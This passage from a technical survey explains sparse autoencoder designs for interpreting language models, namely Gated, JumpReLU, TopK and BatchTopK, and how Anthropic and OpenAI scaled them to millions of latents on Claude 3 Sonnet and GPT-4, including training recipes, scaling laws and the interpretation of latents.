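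Their remedy, published in February 2024, multiplies each latent's activation in a finished autoencoder by a learned factor and trains only these factors, without the L1 penalty. The same latents fire as before, but more strongly. This lowered the squared error by 6% and the increase in the language model's perplexity by 16%. Training the decoder as well brought these reductions to 9% and 24%. The encoder had to stay frozen because training it without the penalty made far more latents active.

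The one-latent formula only partly explains the observed shrinkage. It predicts that shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, but frequently active latents needed more correction than rare ones.

### Separate decisions about firing and strength

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) changed the autoencoder itself in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in April 2024. In an ordinary autoencoder, one number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. A Gated autoencoder calculates the two separately. For a latent with encoder direction w, let π = w·(x − b_dec). The latent fires only if

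π + b_gate > 0

and its activation is then

ReLU(eʳπ + b_mag)

The two biases and the scale r are learned for each latent. Both calculations use the same w, so the encoder has only slightly more parameters. Suppose r and b_mag are 0 and b_gate is −0.5. An input with π = 2 gives an activation of 2, and interference of 0.4 from another feature gives 0. An ordinary latent with a bias of −0.5 would also give 0 for the interference, but it would reduce the 2 to 1.5.

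The on-off step has no useful gradient, so the team applied the L1 penalty to ReLU(π + b_gate) instead. An auxiliary loss trains the gate to fire on the right inputs by penalizing errors when these values are used to reconstruct the activations through a frozen copy of the decoder. The L1 penalty still shrinks the values, but they never enter the final output. Running the decoder twice increases the computation for each training step by 50%.

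To allow for this cost, the team compared Gated autoencoders with ordinary ones that had 50% more latents. On a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated versions gave a better downstream loss at any given L0. At many of the places tested, they needed about half as many active latents to reach the same loss. Shrinkage disappeared almost completely on the one-layer model and Pythia. In a mostly blind test, raters judged 342 latents and found the two kinds of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

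To test whether removing shrinkage explained these gains, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary autoencoder and trained only a scale and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement. The L1 penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which correcting the strengths later could not repair.

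### A learned threshold

A Gated latent is equivalent to a simpler unit. If z = eʳπ + b_mag, the latent fires when z is above the threshold θ = b_mag − eʳb_gate, and its activation is then z. This function is called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained the thresholds directly and replaced the L1 penalty with the L0 penalty that it had stood in for:

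‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

A tiny change in θ makes no difference on nearly every input, so the threshold's gradient is zero. But averaged over all inputs, the loss does change smoothly with θ, because some inputs always lie close to the threshold. Raising θ slightly turns the latent off for those just above it. Each one saves λ and usually adds some reconstruction error. The team estimated the balance from a batch of N inputs:

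gradient for θ ≈ (1/Nε) Σ (2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and the sum covers only inputs whose pre-activations lie within ε/2 of θ. If the latent reduces the error on these inputs by more than λ, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold. When no other latent overlaps with d, the two terms balance at θ = √λ, the cut-off in the table above. The width ε must be large enough to include enough inputs for a steady estimate, but small enough to exclude inputs that are not close to the threshold. The team used ε = 0.001 after scaling the activations.

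*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, using 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU always preserved the model's predictions better than Gated autoencoders, and it did as well as TopK or slightly better. It also avoids the Gated version's auxiliary loss and TopK's partial sorting. Five people rated 405 latents and found the designs similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than Gated autoencoders that fire on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be hard to interpret, but these were never more than 0.06% of the dictionary. The paper calls the result "a mild improvement", which is fair for a comparison on a single model.

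### TopK

OpenAI removed the L1 penalty. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, so the loss contains only the reconstruction error and AuxK. Gao and colleagues took the TopK rule from Makhzani and Frey (2013), whose *k-Sparse Autoencoders* tested it on handwritten digits and photographs of toys, aiming to classify images. The 2013 paper also describes units that die when k is small. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started with k = 100 and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training, much as Anthropic later raised its L1 penalty gradually.

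Makhzani and Frey derived their method from a classical algorithm that alternates between choosing the active units and calculating their strengths. They proved that choosing the k largest readings finds the right units if

kμ ≤ z_k/(2z₁)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, and z₁ and z_k are the strengths of the strongest and weakest active units. If all strengths are equal and k = 32, no overlap may exceed 1/64, or about 0.016. But among any 32,768 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, at least one pair must overlap by 0.036 or more. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that TopK will work on a language model, and the case for it rests on experiments.

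Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better at a given L0 than ordinary ReLU autoencoders, and about as well as Gated ones. They then held L0 at 128 and varied the size of the dictionary. The error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU as the dictionary grew, so TopK's advantage was greatest for large dictionaries, where OpenAI most needed it. In a test with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK did better on downstream loss than all the alternatives, including Gated autoencoders. Even at the same reconstruction error, TopK autoencoders degraded the model's predictions less.

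Like the DeepMind team, Gao and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from removing shrinkage. They kept each autoencoder's decoder and its choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the activations that gave the lowest error. The best activations were larger on average than the original ones in ReLU autoencoders, as shrinkage predicts, but not in TopK autoencoders. The search improved both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the gap must come from which latents are active or from their decoder directions. Two laboratories working on different models thus both concluded that shrinkage was a visible effect of the L1 penalty but not the main harm it did.

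TopK is also easier to control. An L1 coefficient affects L0 only indirectly, so researchers have to train several autoencoders to find a coefficient that gives the L0 they want. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), which uses autoencoders on images, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01 gave averages of about 7 and 151 active latents. The TopK versions had exactly 16 or 32, as specified.

A TopK autoencoder overfits to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues allowed more latents to fire after training, the error fell slightly at first and then became much worse. This is probably because training doesn't measure whether a latent ranked below the top k would help if it fired. They fixed the problem by adding the loss at 4k, weighted by 1/8, to the loss at k. The resulting autoencoder worked over the whole range, but its results at k itself were slightly worse.

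### A budget for the whole batch

Gao and colleagues also suspected that giving every token the same number of latents was wasteful, and suggested fixing only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method keeps the nk largest activations across a batch of n tokens.

Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, the first with pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 and the second with 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 1 and 0.4 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and these values are the true strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 9.3 for TopK and 0.46 for BatchTopK.

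A token's activations shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so after training the method switches to a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation kept. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that fixing the number of active latents for each token amounts to applying a different penalty per active latent on each token, while fixing the number for the whole batch amounts to applying a single penalty, like the λ in JumpReLU's loss.

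In tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error and downstream loss than TopK at the same average L0. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU but had better downstream loss only at the lowest setting, k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

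### Borrowed and new parts

Most of the components in these designs existed before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model:

| Component | First appearance | Original setting | Use in this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating strengths after an L1 penalty has selected the terms | 2007 or earlier | Regression | Rescaling, February 2024 |
| Keeping the k largest activations | 2013 | Image classification | TopK, June 2024 |
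| Approximate gradients through an on-off step | Named in 2013, but older | Networks with on-off units | JumpReLU, July 2024 |
| Activation with a threshold | 2014 | Other autoencoders | JumpReLU, July 2024 |
| Linear units with a separate gate | 2017 | Language models | Gated, April 2024 |
| L1 penalty on the gate alone, with a frozen decoder | 2024 | Sparse autoencoders | Gated, April 2024 |
| One budget of active latents per batch | 2024 | Sparse autoencoders | BatchTopK, 2024 |

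The name JumpReLU dates from 2019, when Erichson, Yao and Mahoney used the function to defend image classifiers against misleading inputs. Earlier in 2024, Glen Taggart had also trained sparse autoencoders with a threshold function, called ProLU, but this did not solve the problems of the L1 penalty.

TopK drew most directly on earlier work, since OpenAI only had to apply an 11-year-old rule at a much larger scale and add remedies for dead latents. DeepMind's designs required more invention. The threshold and the approximate gradient were old, but the team had to work out the gradient of the average loss and show that the approximation estimates it.

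### Comparisons since 2025

The L1 version is now mainly a baseline, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). No single design has replaced it. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for its public dictionaries on the Gemma 3 models, while *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout. TopK also has less of an advantage in controlling sparsity than it once did, because JumpReLU can now be trained towards a chosen L0. *Jumping Ahead* had already proposed a loss for this, λ(L0/target − 1)², and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its JumpReLU versions with L0 targets of 80 and 160.

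Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has achieved the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, but recommend TopK when researchers have little computing power for tuning. They treat these rankings as provisional because the studies use different models, baselines and measures. For example, DeepMind gave its ReLU baseline 50% more latents than the Gated autoencoder, while OpenAI compared dictionaries of equal size.

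A more basic reason for caution about the rankings is that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably make an autoencoder more useful for other tasks, as Barez and colleagues warn, citing the 2025 benchmark SAEBench. The 2024 designs clearly improved the trade-off between sparsity and error, but the evidence that their latents are easier to understand is much weaker. In DeepMind's blind ratings, Gated latents scored higher than ordinary ones, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

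## Claude 3 Sonnet: up to 34 million latents

Anthropic kept the L1 penalty, and the shrinkage it causes, for its largest dictionaries of this period. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. They had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, so even the smallest was eight times the size of the largest dictionary for the one-layer model. Until then, nobody knew whether the method would work at this scale, because the engineering might have proved impractical or large models might have organised their activations differently from small ones.

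All three autoencoders decompose the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so the autoencoder needs less compute. In theory, using the residual stream also helps with features spread over several layers, because it carries the combined output of all earlier layers. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

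Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, so outsiders can only guess the expansion factors. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes by an outside researcher, estimates them at about 83, 333 and 2,833 if the model is as wide as GPT-3. Anthropic's main dictionary in 2023 had an expansion factor of 8.

### What changed after 2023

The autoencoder itself hardly changed. It still had a linear encoder with a ReLU, a linear decoder with separate weights, and a loss made up of squared error and an L1 penalty. It used neither ghost gradients nor gates. Most of the changes were in the training recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024:

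| | One-layer model, 2023 | April 2024 recipe and Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP block | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Length of decoder directions | Fixed at 1 | Free, but included in the penalty |
| Scale of the activations | As the model produces them | Rescaled to a standard average size |
| Remedy for dead latents | Resampling | Gradual increase of the L1 penalty |
| Vectors per training step | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
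| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
| Largest dictionary | 131,072 latents | 33,554,432 latents |

Anthropic considered the change to the decoder directions the most important. The penalty became

λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where fᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. A latent with an activation of 4 and a direction of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 2 to the copy and costs 2λ. An activation of 2 with a direction of length 1 adds the same vector at the same cost. This made the fixed lengths of 2023 unnecessary, along with the gradient correction that went with them.

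Rescaling the activations gives λ roughly the same meaning in every model, so a value that works on a small model is a sensible starting point for a large one.

Large dictionaries trained with the 2023 recipe often had a higher loss than smaller ones and contained many dead or nearly identical latents. With the new recipe, the loss fell consistently as dictionaries grew to several million latents. More computing power alone would therefore have achieved much less in 2023. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so how much each contributed is uncertain. It also listed shrinkage as an unsolved problem. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a new training setup with learned thresholds, based on Google DeepMind's work.

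### The training loss as a measure of quality

Reading latents by hand is too slow for comparing many large runs, so the team compared them by training loss. With λ set to 5, dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents and fewer dead ones.

The choice of λ still required judgement, because losses calculated with different values of λ are not comparable. Anthropic's results for the residual stream of a four-layer model, with 131,072 latents, show the trade-off:

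| λ | Active latents per token | Normalised squared error | Downstream loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

These numbers don't establish 5 as the right value. The team chose coefficients by how useful the latents were for later analysis, so the process still relied on human judgement, though much less often.

Comparing dictionaries by L0 and reconstruction error would have avoided this dependence on λ, but L0 was unstable. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

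The loss is also biased towards the existing design, because it is lower for shrunken activations than for correct ones. Minimising it can improve the training of an L1 autoencoder, but can't show that a design without the L1 penalty would work better. At about the same time, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI found that such designs do work better.

Templeton and colleagues had little confidence that their measure was the best one, and suggested that a different coefficient or objective might work better. Anthropic had warned in April that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at sufficient scale. This is a serious concern for Claude 3 Sonnet, because much of the evidence for the link came from far smaller models.

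### Scaling laws for the size and length of training

Because the team had a single number to minimise, it could plan its runs the way AI laboratories already planned language model training. For activations of a given width, the computing power C needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents F times the number of training steps T. The same amount of computing power can therefore train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer.

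The researchers trained many combinations and found the one with the lowest loss at each budget. The best values approximately followed power laws:

F ∝ Cᵖ and T ∝ C^q, with p + q = 1

The exponents add to 1 because F times T must grow in proportion to C. In the experiments, p was somewhat larger than q. If p were 0.55 and q 0.45, for example, the best use of 100 times more compute would be to train 12.6 times as many latents for 7.9 times as many steps. The lowest achievable loss also fell approximately as a power law, so small runs gave an estimate of the loss a larger run would reach.

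These experiments all used the same learning rate. The team then tried other rates at the best combinations of F and T, and found that the optimal rate fell as the budget grew, again roughly as a power law. They extended this trend to the Claude 3 Sonnet runs, tried a few rates near the predicted value and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The scaling laws determined the number of training steps for the largest dictionary. They were only a rough guide to its size, since the number of latents in all three dictionaries is a power of two. The larger dictionaries reached lower losses, as predicted, even though 65% of the latents in the largest were dead.

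Scaling laws helped avoid mistakes that would waste a lot of compute. A poor learning rate wastes little compute on a four-layer model, but it can waste the whole run on a dictionary of 34 million latents. Scaling laws were an existing idea, and using them did not change the autoencoder itself.

### Storing and shuffling the activations

A language model produces activations one passage at a time. In the 2023 experiments, each passage supplied 250 vectors and each training step used 8,192. Without shuffling, the vectors for one step would have come from about 33 passages and provided no training signal for latents representing subjects those passages didn't mention. After a full shuffle across 40 million passages, hardly any two vectors in the same step come from the same passage.

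*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports that shuffling made no apparent difference in quick tests on a one-layer model. But in a larger model, more of each activation probably reflects the passage as a whole, so neighbouring tokens would have more similar vectors and shuffling would matter more.

To shuffle the vectors fully, researchers first have to store them. At 2 bytes per number, the 2023 dataset takes up

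8 billion vectors × 512 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 8 terabytes

For a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, an illustrative width for a large model, the same number of vectors would take up 131 terabytes.

That is far more than one machine can hold in memory, but several machines can shuffle it in passes. Suppose each machine can hold 100 gigabytes. In the first pass, the machines read the data and write each vector to one of 100 files, picked at random. For the 2023 dataset, each file then contains about 80 gigabytes. In the second pass, each machine loads one file at a time, shuffles it in memory and writes it back. Reading the files one after another then gives the whole dataset in random order.

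With 131 terabytes, each of the 100 files would contain 1.3 terabytes, which is still too large for the final shuffle, so the machines first need an extra pass to split each file into 100 smaller ones of about 13 gigabytes. The wider model therefore needs three passes instead of two, and each pass reads and writes the whole dataset, which is 16 times as large.

### Splitting the autoencoder across chips

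The autoencoder also becomes too large for one chip. With the same illustrative width, the largest dictionary would have

2 × 33,554,432 × 8,192 ≈ 550 billion weights

The largest autoencoder of 2023 had 134 million weights. Training the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder with 34 million latents would take about 6.6 terabytes of memory at 4 bytes per number, because Adam stores two running averages alongside every weight. That would fill more than 80 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting gradients and data.

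An L1 autoencoder is fairly easy to divide, because its latents don't compete directly for a place among the active ones. Each chip can hold the encoder and decoder weights for its own share of the latents. With 128 chips, each would have 262,144 latents, twice as many as the largest dictionary of 2023. One training step would then work as follows:

1. Every chip receives the same activation vectors x.
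2. Each chip calculates the activations of its own latents and their contribution to the copy.
3. The chips add their contributions together to get x̂, and each receives the total.
4. Each chip calculates the error x − x̂ and updates its own weights.

The chips exchange only vectors as wide as the residual stream, not the much longer lists of latent activations. This doesn't change the autoencoder's mathematics, but the chips have to stay synchronized and receive data quickly enough. *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a forum summary of a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, describes this kind of distributed infrastructure as the real challenge in scaling up. Autoencoders for the smaller models had run on a single GPU.

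### Collecting examples for each latent

To interpret a latent, researchers need to see the texts that activate it. Anthropic's online browser shows texts drawn from the 20 that activate each latent most strongly, along with a random sample of its other activations. Collecting these examples takes another large computation. Finding 20 examples for a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens requires processing about 200 million tokens.

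Storing the activation of every latent on each of those tokens would take nearly 7 quadrillion numbers. Almost all of them are zero, and since an average of 300 latents are active per token, only about 60 billion would need to be stored.

These activations come out token by token but must be grouped by latent for the browser. One solution is to give each machine a different part of the text and have it keep the 20 strongest examples for each latent. Merging the machines' lists then gives the correct top 20, because any example in the overall top 20 must also be in the top 20 on its own machine. For 34 million latents, the final lists contain up to 671 million examples.

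### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. Anthropic's researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

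This transfer is good evidence that the latent represents more than a string of letters. A 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports similar latents in later models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One fires on eyes in prose, in faces made of typed characters and in code that draws a face.

Some latents stand for ideas that are harder to define. One in the smallest dictionary fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero, invalid inputs to functions and many other mistakes in code, so it wasn't simply a detector of typing errors. Another latent fired on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on a function named "bar" if "bar" called another function that added numbers, but not if that other function multiplied them.

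Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the latents merely duplicated the model's neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is very high, since in a simulation the best match among unrelated random signals was below 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 does show that the neuron and the latent are related, as one would expect if a polysemantic neuron responds to bridges among other things. But such a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the latent's activation, so it is a poor substitute. Automated interpretability scores were also significantly higher on average for 100 random latents than for 100 random neurons.

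### Changing the model's behaviour

A latent could match a concept well without the model making any use of it. To test this, the researchers clamped latents, meaning that they set a latent's activation to a chosen value c while the model was running. This adds

(c − f)d

to the residual stream, where f is the latent's usual activation and d its decoder direction. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude with this latent amplified. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, it mentioned the bridge in response to almost any query.

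The experiments with code are more convincing because they test more specific predictions. Setting the latent for code errors to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have output without the mistake and, with a slightly different prompt, rewrite the code correctly. When the researchers clamped the addition latent on a prompt containing a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

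The researchers chose these examples by hand. In a broader experiment, published in Anthropic's April 2024 update, Jack Lindsey set the activations of many latents in a four-layer model to zero or doubled them. Compared with other changes to the activations, this raised the model's loss significantly more than chance would predict. The results were preliminary, but they suggest that latents in general affect what the model does.

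Latents can also help to explain a particular prediction. One prompt stated that John wanted to be alone and then began a sentence with "John feels". The researchers estimated how much each latent favoured "sad" over "happy" by calculating

f(g·d)

where g is the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the two words. The two latents with the largest effect stood for wanting to be alone and for sadness. Ranking the latents by activation alone was less helpful, as the top few included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". The formula is only an approximation, but in the cases studied it had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of actually turning latents off.

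### Names based on the strongest examples

The Golden Gate Bridge latent often fires on text unrelated to the bridge. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clear match). The strongest activations matched well, but ratings fell as activations weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a typical activation was rated 0, and estimates from the published graph that fewer than 10% were strong enough to justify the latent's name.

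Templeton and colleagues reported the problem themselves and suggested several causes. The model might use weak activations for related ideas, such as other landmarks in San Francisco, or to express uncertainty. The autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or the feature's name might be slightly wrong.

They also replied that strong activations matter most to the model. Suppose 90% of a latent's activations have a strength of 1 and 10% have a strength of 8. The strong ones then make up 47% of the total activation and 88% of the sum of squares. The sum of squares is how much the reconstruction error would rise without the latent if no other latent overlapped with it. By this measure, a name that fits only a tenth of the activations can still describe most of the latent's contribution. Anthropic later reported test scores weighted by activation strength, as well as plain averages, on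 the Transformer Circuits Thread.

This reply justifies the names as shorthand for strong activations. Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum supports the names less than it seems to, because that value is far outside the latent's normal range and we learn little from it about the latent's weak activations.

The objection is stronger if someone wants to use latents as alarms. An alarm that went off whenever the code-error latent fired would raise many false alarms, and one with a high threshold would miss some errors. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting very weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. The learned thresholds that Anthropic later adopted work in a similar way. But Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous measure of how often a latent fires when its concept is present. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*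 proposes testing this for the bridge latent by searching a large collection of text for the bridge's name and recording the latent's activation each time.

### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries divide topics more finely. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. They also cover new topics. The two larger dictionaries had latents for earthquakes near those for San Francisco, while the smallest had no similar latents there.

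To find out which concepts get their own latent, the researchers tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model a short prompt ending in each name and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. The researchers also estimated how often each name occurs in text like the autoencoder's training data.

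Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. The threshold frequency was similar in all four categories and depended on the number of *live* latents. A dictionary with N live latents had an even chance of having a latent for a concept that occurs slightly less than once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. Adjusting for the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

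Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in many collections is about 1/n as common as the first. If features follow this law and dictionaries learn the most common ones first, a dictionary needs ten times as many latents to reach concepts that are a tenth as common.

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If the autoencoder must also see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data would have to grow by the same factor. The computing power needed is proportional to latents times data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards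 nearer-term safety work.

The autoencoder's copy can still include a concept that has no latent of its own. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City, but someone looking for a single latent for New York City wouldn't find one.

The experiment also doesn't show whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in Claude 3 Sonnet's, because both trained on much the same mixture of text. If it's the autoencoder's data, researchers could find latents for a rare subject by training the autoencoder on more text about it, without enlarging the dictionary. A reply to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* recommends this approach and describes an autoencoder trained only on chess data, whose latents were all about chess. But the language model had also had extra training on chess,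 so the example doesn't settle the question.

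## GPT-4: 16 million latents

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 came out in June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which sets the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty coefficient. They could therefore hold that number fixed, compare dictionaries by reconstruction error alone, and work out a formula for how the error depends on dictionary size. TopK also made the autoencoder harder to split across chips, because selecting the largest activations requires comparing latents on different chips.

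The team trained its largest dictionary, which has about 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. The dictionary decomposes the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The researchers wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. They scaled every activation vector to length 1, so that each token counts equally, and divided the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the average vector. A normalised error of 0.30 therefore means that the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation.

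The GPT-4 experiments used passages of only 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that the residual stream contains more features at those positions. The reconstruction error on long documents is therefore probably higher than the published figures. They also acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

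### Splitting a TopK autoencoder

The team split the largest autoencoder into 512 parts of about 32,768 latents each. Before the decoder can run, the chips have to compare their candidates for the top k, a step that an L1 autoencoder doesn't need.

In the safe method, every chip sends its k largest values to all the others. OpenAI reduced this traffic with a "capacity factor of 2", which normally means that each chip can submit up to twice its average share. If k is 128 and there are 16 chips, the average share is 8, so each chip submits at most 16 candidates and the chips exchange at most 256 values per token instead of 2,048. If one chip holds 20 of the true top 128, four are lost and weaker latents on other chips replace them.

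Two standard ways of training large networks did not help, because they rely on many layers. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, but an autoencoder has only an encoder and a decoder. Fully sharded data parallelism spreads the weights over all the chips and has each chip collect one complete layer just before using it. This saves memory when each layer is a small part of the network, but each layer of an autoencoder holds half the weights. Chips training a deep network can also exchange data for one layer while calculating another, but an autoencoder's two layers leave little opportunity for that.

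Most of the experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in much of the earlier work. Larger batches reduce the overhead of running many chips in parallel. Training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps at this batch size, compared with nearly 20 million at 2,048. Batch size affected the error reached with a given amount of compute. But on GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained until they stopped improving reached about the same error with any batch size, as long as the other settings suited it.

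### Skipping the zeros

Ordinary code for one training step does six large calculations: the encoder's and decoder's passes over the data, and the gradients for the decoder weights, the latent activations, the encoder weights and the shared bias. If k is 32, nearly all the numbers in most of these calculations are zeros. The team wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that skip the zeros, so the decoder adds up 32 directions for each token instead of 16 million.

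The team computed the gradient for the shared bias by summing the pre-activation gradients over the whole batch before multiplying by the encoder weights, so they had to multiply only one vector instead of 131,072.

Only the encoder's pass remains dense, because finding the largest pre-activations requires calculating all of them. This leaves one dense calculation instead of six, so compute falls by a factor that approaches six as the latents become sparser. The encoder's pass then takes up much of the remaining compute, and the pre-activations take up much of the memory. A full batch with 16 million latents produces 2.2 trillion pre-activations. Storing them all at once, at 2 bytes each, would take 4.4 terabytes, or 8.6 gigabytes for each of the 512 parts.

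Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest scales, and that their largest autoencoders would not have been feasible without the systems work. They don't break down the tenfold figure, so the kernels' share of it is unknown. Answering questions about the paper online, they called the engineering for scaling up "a big part of the contribution". Before starting the big run, they had also tested TopK extensively at small scale and worked out how to adjust the settings for larger dictionaries.

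### Training to a budget or to convergence

The team studied two ways of deciding how long to train. The first follows Anthropic, which looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget even if the autoencoder would have kept improving. Gao and colleagues fitted their results with

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

where C is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining took. The formula gives an error of 0.31 for a ten-millionth of that compute and 0.24 for a hundred-thousandth. It also gives a rough value for the systems work. With a tenth of the compute, the part of the error above 0.09 would be 21% larger, so an error of 0.24 would become 0.27.

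Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Only the loss matters for a language model, because people train it for its predictions, but researchers train an autoencoder for its latents and have little interest in its reconstructions. A larger dictionary can also reach a lower error without having better latents, because the choice of active latents carries more information. There are about 2^522 ways to choose 32 latents out of 2^20, and about 2^650 out of 2^24. A dictionary with a latent for every possible activation vector would reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

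The paper's alternative is to train each autoencoder until its error has almost stopped falling. This shows how well a dictionary of a given size can do with unlimited compute, and it avoids judging latents before they are fully trained. A larger dictionary still has an advantage at convergence, though, because it has more combinations of latents to choose from.

OpenAI did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much compute. The highest usable learning rate fell as 1/√n, so it would be a quarter as high. The token trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per latent keeps falling.

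### A law for size and sparsity

For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula to the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32, η = −0.085

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term depends only on k, so it is a floor that adding latents does not lower. For k = 32, ln k is 3.466, and for n = 2^20, ln n is 13.863. The two exponents are then

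−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466 − 0.017 × 13.863 − 0.042 × 3.466 × 13.863 = −1.85

−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466 = −1.61

The terms are 0.157 and 0.199, and the predicted error is 0.356. With k fixed at 32, the formula simplifies to 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.199, which gives:

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
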